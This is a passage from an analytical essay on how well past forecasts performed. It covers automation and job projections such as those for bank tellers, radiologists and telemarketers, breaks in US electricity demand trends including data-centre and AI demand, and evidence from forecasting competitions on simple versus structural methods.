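Many people read the 47% figure as a forecast of jobs lost. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, collects headlines of the period, including one that robots might take as many as 800 million jobs. The BLS article also treats the 47% as a fall in employment over 20 years. On that reading, American employment would have dropped from about 150 million in 2014 to 110 million in 2024, but BLS counted 170 million. The log error is −0.44, compared with −0.12 for assuming no change in the number of jobs, which gives a skill of −2.6. Assuming a constant employment rate would have come closer still, because the adult population grew.

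The automation forecast does better as a ranking of occupations. Atalay found that its scores explained 18.5% of the variation in how fast occupations grew between 2010 and 2019, with higher-scoring occupations growing more slowly. The official projections explained 25.6%. Together they explained about a third, so the scores contained information that the official projections lacked.

A later study of 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), found a weaker result. On average, employment fell by 3% in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk, fell by 6% in those rated moderate-risk, and rose by 8% in those rated low-risk. The largest fall (telemarketers, −51%) and the largest rise (models, +131%) were both in the high-risk group. The 70 occupations came from lists of the jobs most and least suited to AI assistance,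 so they aren't a random sample, and the pandemic affected all of them.

Similarly, an earlier list of jobs that firms could move abroad marked about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but Anthropic's researchers note that most of them were still growing healthily a decade later. BLS now publishes its own categories of AI exposure and warns that exposure doesn't imply job loss.

### Official projections for single occupations

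BLS publishes ten-year employment projections for every occupation. It first projects the size of the economy and the output of each industry, then estimates how many workers each industry will need. Finally, it divides those workers among occupations, using each industry's current mix of occupations and any expected changes in it. Pilots, for example, make up about 16% of the workers at scheduled airlines.

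BLS mostly extrapolates past trends, with some judgement about technology. It assumes that technology will keep changing employment at roughly its past pace unless there is convincing evidence otherwise. Researchers have compared its projections with two naive forecasts. One assumes that each group will grow as fast as it did in the previous period, and the other assumes that each occupation will keep its share of all jobs.

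| Projection | Naive forecast | Official error | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000, 12 industry sectors | Same growth as 1976–88 | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| 1988–2000, 174 industries | Same growth as 1976–88 | 18.8% | 24.6% |
| 1988–2000, 9 occupational groups | Same growth as 1976–88 | 5.9% | 13.8% |
| 2014–24, 22 occupational groups | Same share of jobs | 9.6 points | 11.5 points |
| 2014–24, 820 occupations | Same share of jobs | 19.6 points | 21.1 points |

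The first three rows, from Stekler and Thomas, show the average percentage error. The last two, from BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, show the total error in occupations' shares of all jobs, in percentage points.

The official BLS projections are usually more accurate than a naive forecast whose only information about each occupation is its current size, but not by much. For detailed occupations in 2014–24, their error was only 7% smaller. They were closer in 475 occupations and further off in 345. BLS correctly predicted whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because most groups grow when the whole economy does.

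Predicting which occupations will outgrow the economy is much harder. BLS got this right only 52% of the time for 2008–18, about as good as a coin toss, and 67% of the time for the decade ending in 2022. Rosenthal (1999) found in *The quality of BLS projections* that broad occupational trends had been fairly predictable but that accuracy had not improved over time. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the official forecasts have added little to a straight-line extrapolation.

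Knowledge of technology sometimes made the projections worse. Some projections of occupational employment for 2000 were too low because the forecasters expected automation that didn't happen. This is the same mistake as in the whole-economy alarms, on a smaller scale.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines do what many people consider a bank teller's main job. Autor reports that the number of machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, from about 100,000 to 400,000. Yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010.

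Between 1988 and 2004, ATMs reduced the number of tellers a branch needed by more than a third. But the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%, partly because ATMs made branches cheaper to run and partly because deregulation let banks open them in more places. Two thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches comes to 93% of the original number of tellers, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

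Teller employment fell after 2010, although people often cite this example as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs. Customers began to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. By 2022 there were about 360,000 tellers, roughly a third fewer than at the peak. The Indicator from Planet Money, an economics programme on American public radio, lists tellers among the occupations that are declining as officially projected.

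Cash machines took over one task inside a branch, so opening more branches still created work for tellers. Banking apps removed the reason to visit a branch, and making branches cheaper to run couldn't protect teller jobs from that. A forecaster in 2010 who extrapolated from thirty years of stable teller employment would have been badly wrong, and so would one in 1980 who predicted that cash machines would reduce it.

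### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that software would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years later, American radiologists are in demand. GlobeSt reports that their employment is still growing, that hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earn $520,000 a year on average. Regulators have cleared hundreds of image-reading programs, but regulation and insurance rules limit how far the software can work without a doctor. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and faster reading allows hospitals to order more scans.

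Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, whether or not his forecast about software was right. Training a radiologist takes many years, so a country that had followed the advice would now have a serious shortage. But the history of bank tellers is a reason not to treat the future of radiologists' jobs as settled. Teller numbers held up for decades while machines did part of the work, then fell when customers no longer needed tellers for the rest.

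### Telemarketers

Some occupations do collapse. BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would fall by 11% from 2008 to 2018, but its data show a fall of 51%, from 342,000 to 168,000. BLS then projected 7% growth from 2010 to 2020, but Atalay reports that the number fell by almost half. Frey and Osborne had given telemarketers a 99% chance of automation.

The five steps explain why nothing protected these jobs. Telemarketing consists largely of one task, so workers had little else to move on to within the job. Software and recorded calls were cheap to adopt. Making calls cheaper didn't help because the people receiving them didn't want more. With an elasticity of 0.5, productivity would have to rise fourfold to halve employment in a decade, which seems too much. Demand for the calls themselves more likely shrank, as people blocked or ignored them and firms moved their advertising online.

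But a forecaster could have made a better projection without understanding any of this. The number of telemarketers had already fallen by 37% between 1999 and 2009, and another 37% fall would have left 216,000 in 2018. That forecast has a skill of 0.64 relative to a forecast of no change, compared with 0.16 for the official projection. The number of computer programmers fell by 41% over the decade. The previous decade's trend implied a 30% fall, while BLS had projected 3%.

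### When the trend won

Telemarketers and programmers are hand-picked cases. The BLS article lists 27 occupations that writers on automation have used as examples, from lorry drivers to lawyers, and gives enough data on 26 of them for a broader hindcast. The table compares three forecasts of 2018 employment by their average absolute log error.

| Forecast made from 2008 | All 26 occupations | 5 that had shrunk by more than 15% | 5 that had grown by more than 30% |
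|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Same growth as in 1999–2009 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Official projection | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Across all 26 occupations, the three methods are almost equally accurate, but their accuracy differs for occupations that had been shrinking or growing fast. Most of the fast-shrinking occupations kept shrinking, which BLS underestimated, while most of the fast-growing ones slowed down, as BLS expected. The number of interpreters, for instance, had nearly tripled in ten years and then grew by about half.

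This evidence is weak because each of the extreme groups has only five occupations. The growth rates also include a recession year that a forecaster in 2008 hadn't yet seen. Writers on automation may have chosen some of the occupations because they were already shrinking, which would make the trend look like a better predictor than it is.

Trend extrapolation was most clearly the better method for the economy as a whole, where assuming an unchanged employment rate was more accurate than every forecast of mass job loss. It was also better for occupations already in steep decline. Knowledge of the technology was more useful for ranking occupations, since Frey and Osborne's scores improved on the official projections even though their 47% figure failed as a forecast of job losses. It would also have helped with bank tellers after 2010, when earlier employment trends gave no sign of the fall.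 To use that knowledge well, a forecaster had to ask whether the new technology would perform part of the service or remove the customer's need for the service.

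## Noticing when a trend breaks, with energy demand as the example

Bank teller numbers broke from a stable trend when customers took up banking apps. The strongest case against extrapolation is American electricity demand, which broke from a longer and much steadier trend in the 1970s. Because power plants take years to build, utilities that missed the change had ordered plants to meet demand that never came.

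### Seven per cent a year

For decades before 1973, US electricity use grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years. Growth topped 5% in most years of the 1950s and 1960s and often came close to 10%, as Ritchie shows in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*

The US Atomic Energy Commission projected this growth forward in a 1962 report. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range American energy forecasts, describes the report as an effort to sell nuclear plants. The report combined the historical growth of electricity with optimistic estimates of nuclear costs, and assumed that nuclear power would supply a rising share. At 7% a year, demand would have grown thirteenfold between 1962 and 2000. The growth rates in Ritchie's data imply that it grew roughly fourfold.

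Another forecaster of the 1960s, Chauncey Starr, extrapolated the growth in the share of US energy used to generate electricity. At its growth rate of 2.6% a year, the share would have reached 50% by 2000, but it was actually 33%. Had the trend continued, generating electricity would have used all US energy by about 2027. The room-to-grow check from the section on computing shows that this trend had to end, but not when.

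A 1956 United Nations forecast of world electricity demand shows how much the forecast horizon matters. Bloomberg News' *Over-Estimating the Short Term and Under-Estimating the Long Term* (2021) compares the forecast with actual demand. The actual figures below are calculated from the percentage errors it reports.

| World electricity demand | 1952 | 1975 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN forecast (terawatt-hours) | about 1,000 (starting level) | 5,000 | 19,000 |
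| Actual (terawatt-hours) | about 1,000 | about 5,400 | about 12,750 |
| Error | | 7% too low | almost 49% too high |
| Log error | | −0.07 | +0.40 |

In 1975, after 23 years, the forecast was nearly perfect, with no sign of the error that would follow over the next 25. The UN had assumed that growth would slow from a little over 7% a year to about 5.5% after 1975, but the actual rate after 1975 was about 3.5%. A gap of two percentage points is hard to notice in any single year, but it compounds to about 60% over 25 years. The earlier underestimate reduced the final error to 49%. Without the assumed slowdown, the forecast for 2000 would have been about 29,000 terawatt-hours, and the log error twice as large.

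### The forecasts for 2000

In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and oil prices jumped. Prices jumped again in 1979. Before these jumps, American energy use had risen in step with the economy, and many forecasters treated that link as fixed.

Many forecasts targeted the year 2000, which makes it useful for comparing methods. The table shows total energy use, not just electricity, in exajoules (EJ). Americans used 105 EJ in 2000, according to the chart in Craig and colleagues' review (their text gives 103). The figures for the two 1979 team studies come from Joskow (2003), *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, and are converted from American units.

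| Forecast | Method | Energy use in 2000 (EJ) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends by sector, plus judgement | 141 | +0.29 |
| US government, before the embargo | Growth of 3.6% a year, in step with the economy | 201 | +0.65 |
| US government, 1975 | The same, revised for higher prices and new policies | 172 | +0.49 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Econometric model | 168 | +0.47 |
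| Sam Schurr's team, 1979 | Detailed study of each sector | 120 | +0.14 |
| Hans Landsberg's team, 1979 | Price response and economic growth | 127 | +0.19 |
| No growth after 1976 | Naive benchmark | 78 | −0.30 |

The US Department of Energy had collected several dozen forecasts from the 1970s, and the actual figure was at the very bottom of their range. Assuming no growth would have been more accurate than either government forecast.

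The 1963 forecast was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because two errors happened to cancel. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and much more slowly in the 1970s. By 2000 the forecast was about a third too high, so checking it only in 1980 would have made the method look more accurate than it was.

Structural models did not reliably do better. Hudson and Jorgenson used an econometric model, which estimates from past data how energy use responds to prices and incomes. They assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual ones in 2000, but their forecast of energy use was still 60% too high. Later researchers found that models of this kind matched actual energy use only with prices several times higher than the real ones. In these models, energy use responded to prices as much as it had in the past, but high prices did not speed up the invention of more efficient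 equipment.

The two team studies did much better, with errors of 15–20%. But Joskow points out that they overestimated the growth in energy use since 1976 by 60–80%. Some of their errors also cancelled out. Schurr's team was 45% too high for industry, largely because it expected manufacturing to grow faster than the economy, when manufacturing grew more slowly. The team was about 40% too low for transport, because it expected the miles people drove to rise by 38% when they rose by about 150%. Both teams assumed higher energy prices than Americans ended up paying. With the right prices, their methods would have forecast more energy use, and their errors would have been larger.

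### Lovins and the response to prices

The exception was a scenario by Amory Lovins, a physicist who argued in 1976 that the country could choose a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy. His figure for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, though nearly every other forecaster had thought such a low number implausible.

Lovins drew on engineering calculations of how much energy people needed for the things they wanted. People use fuel to get warm rooms, lit offices and a way to get to work, and the amount they need depends on the furnace, the lamp and the car. Engineers who studied this equipment in the 1970s found that it was far less efficient than made economic sense. The country could therefore still save a lot of energy cheaply, and a graph of past energy use could not have shown this.

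The oil shocks gave people a reason to use those savings. Their response was larger than most forecasters expected because much of it took years. A family whose heating bill doubles can turn down the thermostat that evening, but it will replace the furnace only when the old one wears out. If energy prices rise by 50%, people use 4% less energy when the price elasticity of demand is 0.1 and 18% less when it is 0.5. A forecaster who measured the response over a year or two might find an elasticity near 0.1 and miss the larger long-run response.

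The savings also lasted after prices fell, because insulation stays in a house when oil gets cheaper and the government had by then passed efficiency laws. Schurr's team expected the energy used for heating homes to fall by 10%, and it fell by about 23%, although prices were lower and the population larger than they had assumed. Joskow thinks appliance standards, efficiency labels and building codes probably explain the difference. All three were second-order adaptations that the price shock had helped bring about.

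One success doesn't prove that Lovins's method was better. He was arguing for what the country could do, and did not attach a probability to it. His path had energy use falling by the end of the century, but it was rising by 1.7% a year, so his path and actual use happened to cross near 2000. He had renewables supplying about a quarter of energy that year, but they supplied 7%. Still, his reasoning about efficiency was right, and anyone could have made the same argument at the time.

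Many experts rejected Lovins's work because they disliked its conclusion. When researchers asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade the studies of the period, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave his work an E for quality, the lowest mark, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−.

In the 1960s, planners at the oil company Shell presented its managers with several scenarios, including one in which a few oil-producing countries gained the power to restrict supply. These scenarios can't be scored as forecasts, but Craig and colleagues credit them with helping Shell react faster to the 1973 oil crisis.

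### How the utilities revised their forecasts

American power companies pooled their forecasts each year through the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a summary by the US government laboratory NREL, gives the growth they expected over the following ten years.

| Year of forecast | Expected growth a year | Implied rise over ten years |
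|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 66% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 58% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 48% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 34% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 24% |

Actual growth in the 1980s was about 3% a year. The utilities' forecast didn't fall to that rate until 1982, nine years after the embargo, and they then cut it further, to 2.0% in 1988. It stayed within 0.1 points of that until 1992. By about 1990, demand was running ahead of their forecasts, and they stopped cutting.

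Forecasters overestimated demand for several reasons. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, attributes the error to the unexpected slowdown in the economy. It also suggests that forecasters either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. NREL adds that factories began to generate more of their own power and that utilities paid customers to save electricity.

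Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, examined whether the industry should have seen the slowdown sooner by comparing the published projections with simple standard models. A rough version of the test needs only the figures above and takes 3% a year as the actual growth over ten years.

| Forecast made in 1977 | Growth over ten years | Log error | Skill against "no change" |
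|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | −0.30 | 0 |
| Pre-1973 trend (7% a year) | 97% | +0.38 | −0.29 |
| Utilities (5.7% a year) | 74% | +0.26 | 0.12 |

The utilities' forecast was more accurate than the old trend, but barely more accurate than a forecast of no growth. Their 1980 forecast was much better, with a skill of about 0.67. More complicated methods would not have helped. Craig and colleagues cite a study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 in which econometric techniques failed to outperform trend extrapolation and judgement in every sector.

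### Signs of a break

One sign of the break was that the utilities cut their forecasts eight times in a row between 1977 and 1985. If a forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, the next revision is as likely to be up as down, so the chance of eight straight cuts is 1 in 256. After three or four cuts, the utilities had good reason to expect another, and could have made it immediately.

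A forecaster can also ask how surprising the new data are. Suppose growth has averaged 7% and individual years typically vary by 2.5 points around that average, which roughly fits the 1950s and 1960s. If growth then drops to 3%, the first year is 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 standard deviations below the old average, which is unusual but not alarming. The average of *k* years varies less, by 2.5 ÷ √*k* points, so an average of 3% is 2.3 standard deviations below after two years and 2.8 after three. Chance alone would produce three such years less than 1% of the time.

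This test shows that something has changed, but a recession would also trigger it, and a recession usually ends. The forecaster still has to look for a lasting cause, such as higher prices, new building codes or a saturated market. In the late 1970s, California's energy planners noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and they correctly concluded that growth in electricity use would slow. Californians used about as much electricity for home air conditioning in 1999 as in 1975.

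A forecaster who is unsure whether a trend has broken can average the old and new growth rates, weighted by the probability of each. Someone who was 70% confident in 1977 that the slowdown would last could have forecast 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 7% = 4.2% a year, then moved closer to 3% as evidence accumulated. The utilities' forecasts did not get as low as 4.2% until 1980.

### The cost of revising late

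The delay mattered because power plants take years to build. In an invented example, a utility's plants take ten years from order to completion. Demand is now 100 units and has always grown by 7% a year, so the plants already on order will raise supply to 184 units in nine years. If growth drops permanently to 3% this year, demand will be 130 units in nine years and won't reach 184 for about 21 years.

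So even a utility that revised its forecast on the first day would have far too many plants on order. If it kept ordering on the old assumption for three more years, it would have enough for about 25 years. It could avoid most of the waste only by canceling partly built plants.

By 2003, when Joskow reviewed the record, American utilities had cancelled about half of the nuclear plants that were under construction or announced in 1979, and had announced no new ones since. The plants they finished went far over budget.

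Forecasting too low can also cause harm, since a utility that orders too few plants may run short of power and can't catch up quickly. But a shortage doesn't prove that the forecast was too low. California's forecasts of peak demand had generally been slightly too high before the blackouts of 2000 and 2001, although many people blamed the state's forecasters for missing the growth in demand. The blackouts had other causes, including a dry winter that cut hydroelectric supply, simultaneous plant shutdowns and badly designed market rules.

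The cheapest protection against a break in the trend is to commit to new capacity less far in advance. NREL noted in 1994 that gas plants, wind turbines and solar panels could be added quickly, so a utility can wait for better evidence before spending on them.

### Data centres: a false alarm and a quiet decade

Data centres have produced the same kind of forecasting problem three times.

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Two decades later, data centres used only about 2% of American electricity, according to an industry estimate in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025). The 1999 claim also covered office computers and other equipment, but even if these had used four times as much electricity as the data centres, the total would have been about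 10%.

Electricity use by data centres roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide. At that pace, it would have risen sixfold from 2005 to 2018. Instead, growth slowed, and use rose very little from 2010 to 2018.

Computing's electricity use is the number of calculations multiplied by the energy each one takes. After 2000, computers' energy efficiency at peak output doubled about every 2.6 years, or 31% a year. Computing could therefore grow by 31% a year, or more than eightfold between 2010 and 2018, without using more electricity. Koomey and colleagues say that the industry had paid little attention to efficiency during the earlier boom and turned to it once power use had doubled. This adaptation resembles the one that followed the oil shocks.

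Some people argue that efficiency can't hold down energy use, because cheaper computing makes people want more of it (the Jevons paradox). Koomey and colleagues reply that the effect depends on how much people gain from the extra computing, and that energy is only one of its costs. Flat energy use in the years after 2010 supports them, at least for that period.

### Data centres and AI

Demand is growing again. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their use had grown by 12% a year for five years, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), which reports on an IEA study. In 2025 their use rose by 17%, while total electricity demand rose by 3% (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, 2026).

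In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. The table shows what simple extrapolation from the same starting point would give.

| Method | Data-centre electricity in 2030 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| No change | 485 |
| Growth of 12% a year, as in the five years to 2024 | about 855 |
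| IEA central projection | 950 |
| Growth of 17% a year, as in 2025 | about 1,060 |

The IEA's projection falls between the two trends, so although it sounds dramatic, it is close to a continuation of recent growth. The agency has hardly changed it since its 2025 report, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that it repeated the message in November. The first year of data fits the projection well, but that is only one year, and the IEA produced both the estimate and the projection. These totals cover all data centres, so AI's share is smaller.

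Electricity use is hard to forecast mainly because it depends on the difference between two fast growth rates, in computing and in efficiency. Energy use per AI task is falling rapidly. If efficiency across all data centres is still improving by 31% a year, and electricity use rose by 17%, then the amount of computing must have grown by about 53%. If computing keeps growing at that pace but efficiency improves by 45% a year, electricity use would rise by about 30% in five years instead of more than doubling. A modest error about efficiency could therefore produce a large error in the forecast. Buyers may also respond to cheaper computing by using more of it.

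Investment could also change the trend. The IEA says growth will depend on what investors expect to earn from AI, and it expects bottlenecks in the near term.

### American forecasts today

Total US electricity use was roughly flat for 15 to 20 years after 2005. In a report that the AI chip maker Nvidia paid for, Koomey and colleagues looked at data up to 2023 and found no sign of explosive growth in national electricity use. They expected data centres to use more, but thought that new factories, electric vehicles and electric heating would matter more in the long run.

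Since then the flat trend has broken. US electricity generation rose by 2.7% in 2025, according to figures in the US Energy Information Administration's monthly forecast, the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Anyone still extending the flat line would be two years late in noticing the change. The growth rate is well below those of the 1960s, and the absolute increase is similar to those in several years of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s.

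The EIA has revised its forecast considerably during 2026. It published the first set of figures below in January (EIA, 2026). Reuters' *US Power Use to Beat Record Highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reported the June set, and Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reported the October set.

| Forecast published in | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Both years together |
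|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1% | 3% | 4.0% |
| June | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| October | 2.2% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| November | 2.7% | 1.2% | 3.9% |

(The November figures are for generation and the others are for consumption, but the two move closely together.)

The forecast for 2026 nearly tripled and the forecast for 2027 fell by more than half, but the two-year total barely changed. The revisions are partly due to weather, since a hot summer raised demand this year and the EIA expects a milder one next year. The utilities' forecasts after 1977, by contrast, were repeatedly revised in the same direction.

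Long-range figures are far less certain. The EIA's long-term projections for electricity use by data-centre servers in 2050 range from 446 to 818 billion kilowatt-hours, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). In its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the EIA presents these as possible outcomes under stated assumptions and warns against treating its baseline as the most likely case.

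Local forecasts project faster growth than the national ones. In 2023 Georgia Power, a utility in a state that has attracted many data centres, forecast that its generation would grow by about 75% in ten years. That is 5.8% a year, almost the same rate as in the utilities' national forecast of 1977. Georgia Power may prove right, since data centres cluster in a few places. But developers often ask several utilities for prices before choosing a site, so one planned data centre can appear in several forecasts. Koomey and colleagues examined a sample of 14 utilities and grid operators and found that their forecasts had usually been too high even during the flat years.

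Utilities have begun to apply stricter rules about which projects they count, and to assign each a probability based on how far along it is. The early sign of a repeat of the 1970s would be utilities cutting forecasts like Georgia Power's several years in a row while the plants ordered to meet that demand are still under construction.

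## Choosing and combining the methods

Neither extrapolation nor structural forecasting did better in all five cases so far. Extrapolation worked for solar prices but failed for electricity after 1973, and structural forecasts had similarly mixed results. Researchers in other fields have compared methods on thousands of forecasts, and their results help explain when each method does better.

### Forecasting competitions

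The best-known comparisons of forecasting methods are the M competitions, named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. Entrants forecast the latest values of many data series without seeing those values.

For about two decades the results favoured simple methods. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, recall that relatively simple methods were as accurate as sophisticated ones in the first three competitions. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, found much the same in 39 published comparisons: 21 showed a negligible difference, 11 favoured the sophisticated method and 7 favoured the simple one. Later work challenged three of the 11. Another three showed only the advantage of exponential smoothing, a method available before 1960 that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight.

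Complex methods then began to win with the fourth competition, M4, which ran in 2018 with 100,000 series, according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M4 competition*. The winning method mixed exponential smoothing with a neural network (Smyl, 2020). *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that it was almost 10% more accurate than the benchmark, a combination of standard methods. But all six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than the benchmark, and 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods.

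In the fifth competition, 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales, split into 42,840 series by product, store and state. The winner's error was 22.4% smaller than that of the best benchmark, which again used exponential smoothing. Only 7.5% of teams beat that benchmark, and more than half did worse than the naive forecast. Another 257 teams had produced forecasts that would have beaten the benchmark but chose others as their final entries. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by 40% on Walmart's total sales but by only about 3% on single products, whose sales are erratic.

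The M5 teams could learn from thousands of related series, but a technology forecaster usually has one series with a few dozen yearly values and wants to forecast ten or twenty years ahead. The earlier results in favour of simple methods are therefore probably the better guide. In technology forecasting, Tsai and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether hybrids of machine learning and older methods outperform the older methods alone.

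The sixth competition asked for forecasts of 100 traded assets. According to *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), entrants found it very difficult to beat the market consistently. In financial markets, people react to forecasts almost immediately. If investors expect a share to rise next month, they buy it now, and the expected rise disappears.

### Structural models against "no change"

Structural forecasting had its most famous failure in a similar market, foreign exchange. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three leading economic models, which explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. One model also included trade balances. Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on data from March 1973 onwards, forecast the dollar's value up to twelve months ahead, then added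 a month of data and repeated this until June 1981.

They also gave the models a large advantage by supplying the actual later values of money supply, income and the other inputs, which no real forecaster would have had. The models still did no better than a forecast that the exchange rate would stay the same. Some variants were slightly more accurate for one currency at one horizon, but none were consistently so. The no-change forecast was also poor, with a typical error of 18% for the yen after a year. Adding the average past drift to it didn't generally help, so it also beat the trend.

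The models had fitted past data reasonably well. Rogoff later explained that a model can fit this well even if it is wrong or its relations are unstable. A structural forecaster should therefore test a model on data not used to build it.

The result is weak evidence about forecasts ten years ahead. In their companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff took the strength of each effect from economic theory instead of estimating it. The models still lost at horizons under twelve months but occasionally won at longer ones.

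### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities of political and economic events, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Every question had a fixed set of answers, so he could compare the experts with random guessing and with non-experts.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far to rely on long-range forecasts. Its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reproduces the scores, and the table converts them into more familiar units. "Long-term" mostly means three to five years.

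| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that expert knowledge made almost no difference to forecast accuracy. He also scored simple statistical rules, including some that extended the recent past, and found no area in which people clearly beat them. This is partly because many of the quantities being forecast usually change little, so a rule that predicts more of the same is right most of the time.

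### Grading technology forecasts by method

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a twenty-year forecast could be up to six years early or late. The last column covers only events that eventually happened.

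| Method | Forecasts | Documents | Success rate | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend | 80 | 3 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend | 37 | 1 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 5 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Role-playing and scenarios | 133 | 4 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 1 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Quantitative trends did significantly better than scenarios and expert opinion. They also did better than models, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and models had slightly smaller timing errors.

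Success seems to have depended more on the document than on the method. The three documents that used quantitative trends had success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. Scenarios and models may also look worse partly because forecasters used them on harder questions. Nine in ten forecasts about the economy came from these methods, and forecasts on that subject succeeded only 18% of the time.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and advises against drawing major conclusions from it. One reason is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, one forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

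An earlier study by the same research group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covered technology alone. It found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, a decline that Mullins did not find.

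Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a far higher score. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and a panel of US Army scientists rated their average accuracy at 76%. A prediction counted as true if the technology existed anywhere in working form by 2020, even if it arrived many years earlier. Fye and colleagues would have counted a very early arrival as a miss. Kott and Perconti also left out technologies that the forecasters failed to predict.

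They and Albright both found that forecasts about information technology did best. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) graded 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80% of those for computers and communications were. Albright suggested that steady trends in capability and cost were already visible in those fields in 1967.

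### Why a correct model can lose to a crude one

A model can describe the world correctly and still forecast badly, because the forecaster has to estimate its numbers. Suppose a quantity really does grow by 1% a year on average, with random variation of about 5 points from year to year. One forecaster estimates the growth rate from the last ten years and extends it. Another ignores growth and forecasts no change. The first has the better model, but ten noisy years give an estimate that is typically wrong by 5 ÷ √10 = 1.6 points a year, which is worse than ignoring growth altogether. After ten years, the typical errors from the formula in the section on solar power are:

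- **Estimated growth:** 5 × √(10 + 10²/10) = 22%
- **No change:** √(5² × 10 + 10²) = 19%

Estimating the growth rate improves the forecast only when the record is longer than (noise ÷ growth)² years, which is 25 years here. For solar modules the threshold was (0.15 ÷ 0.10)², or just over two years, so the trend was easily worth estimating. A structural model usually has more numbers to estimate, and each estimate adds error. Armstrong cites a finding that an unnecessary parameter raises the average squared error by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of past observations, so the increase is 5% with 20 yearly observations.

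Errors also come from the inputs. Suppose a city knows that water use falls by 0.5% for every 1% rise in price. If the price ends up 40% higher than the city expected, water use will be about 15% below the forecast. A simple trend that usually misses by 10% would have been more accurate. Meese and Rogoff's test removed this problem, so real structural forecasts should do even worse than theirs did.

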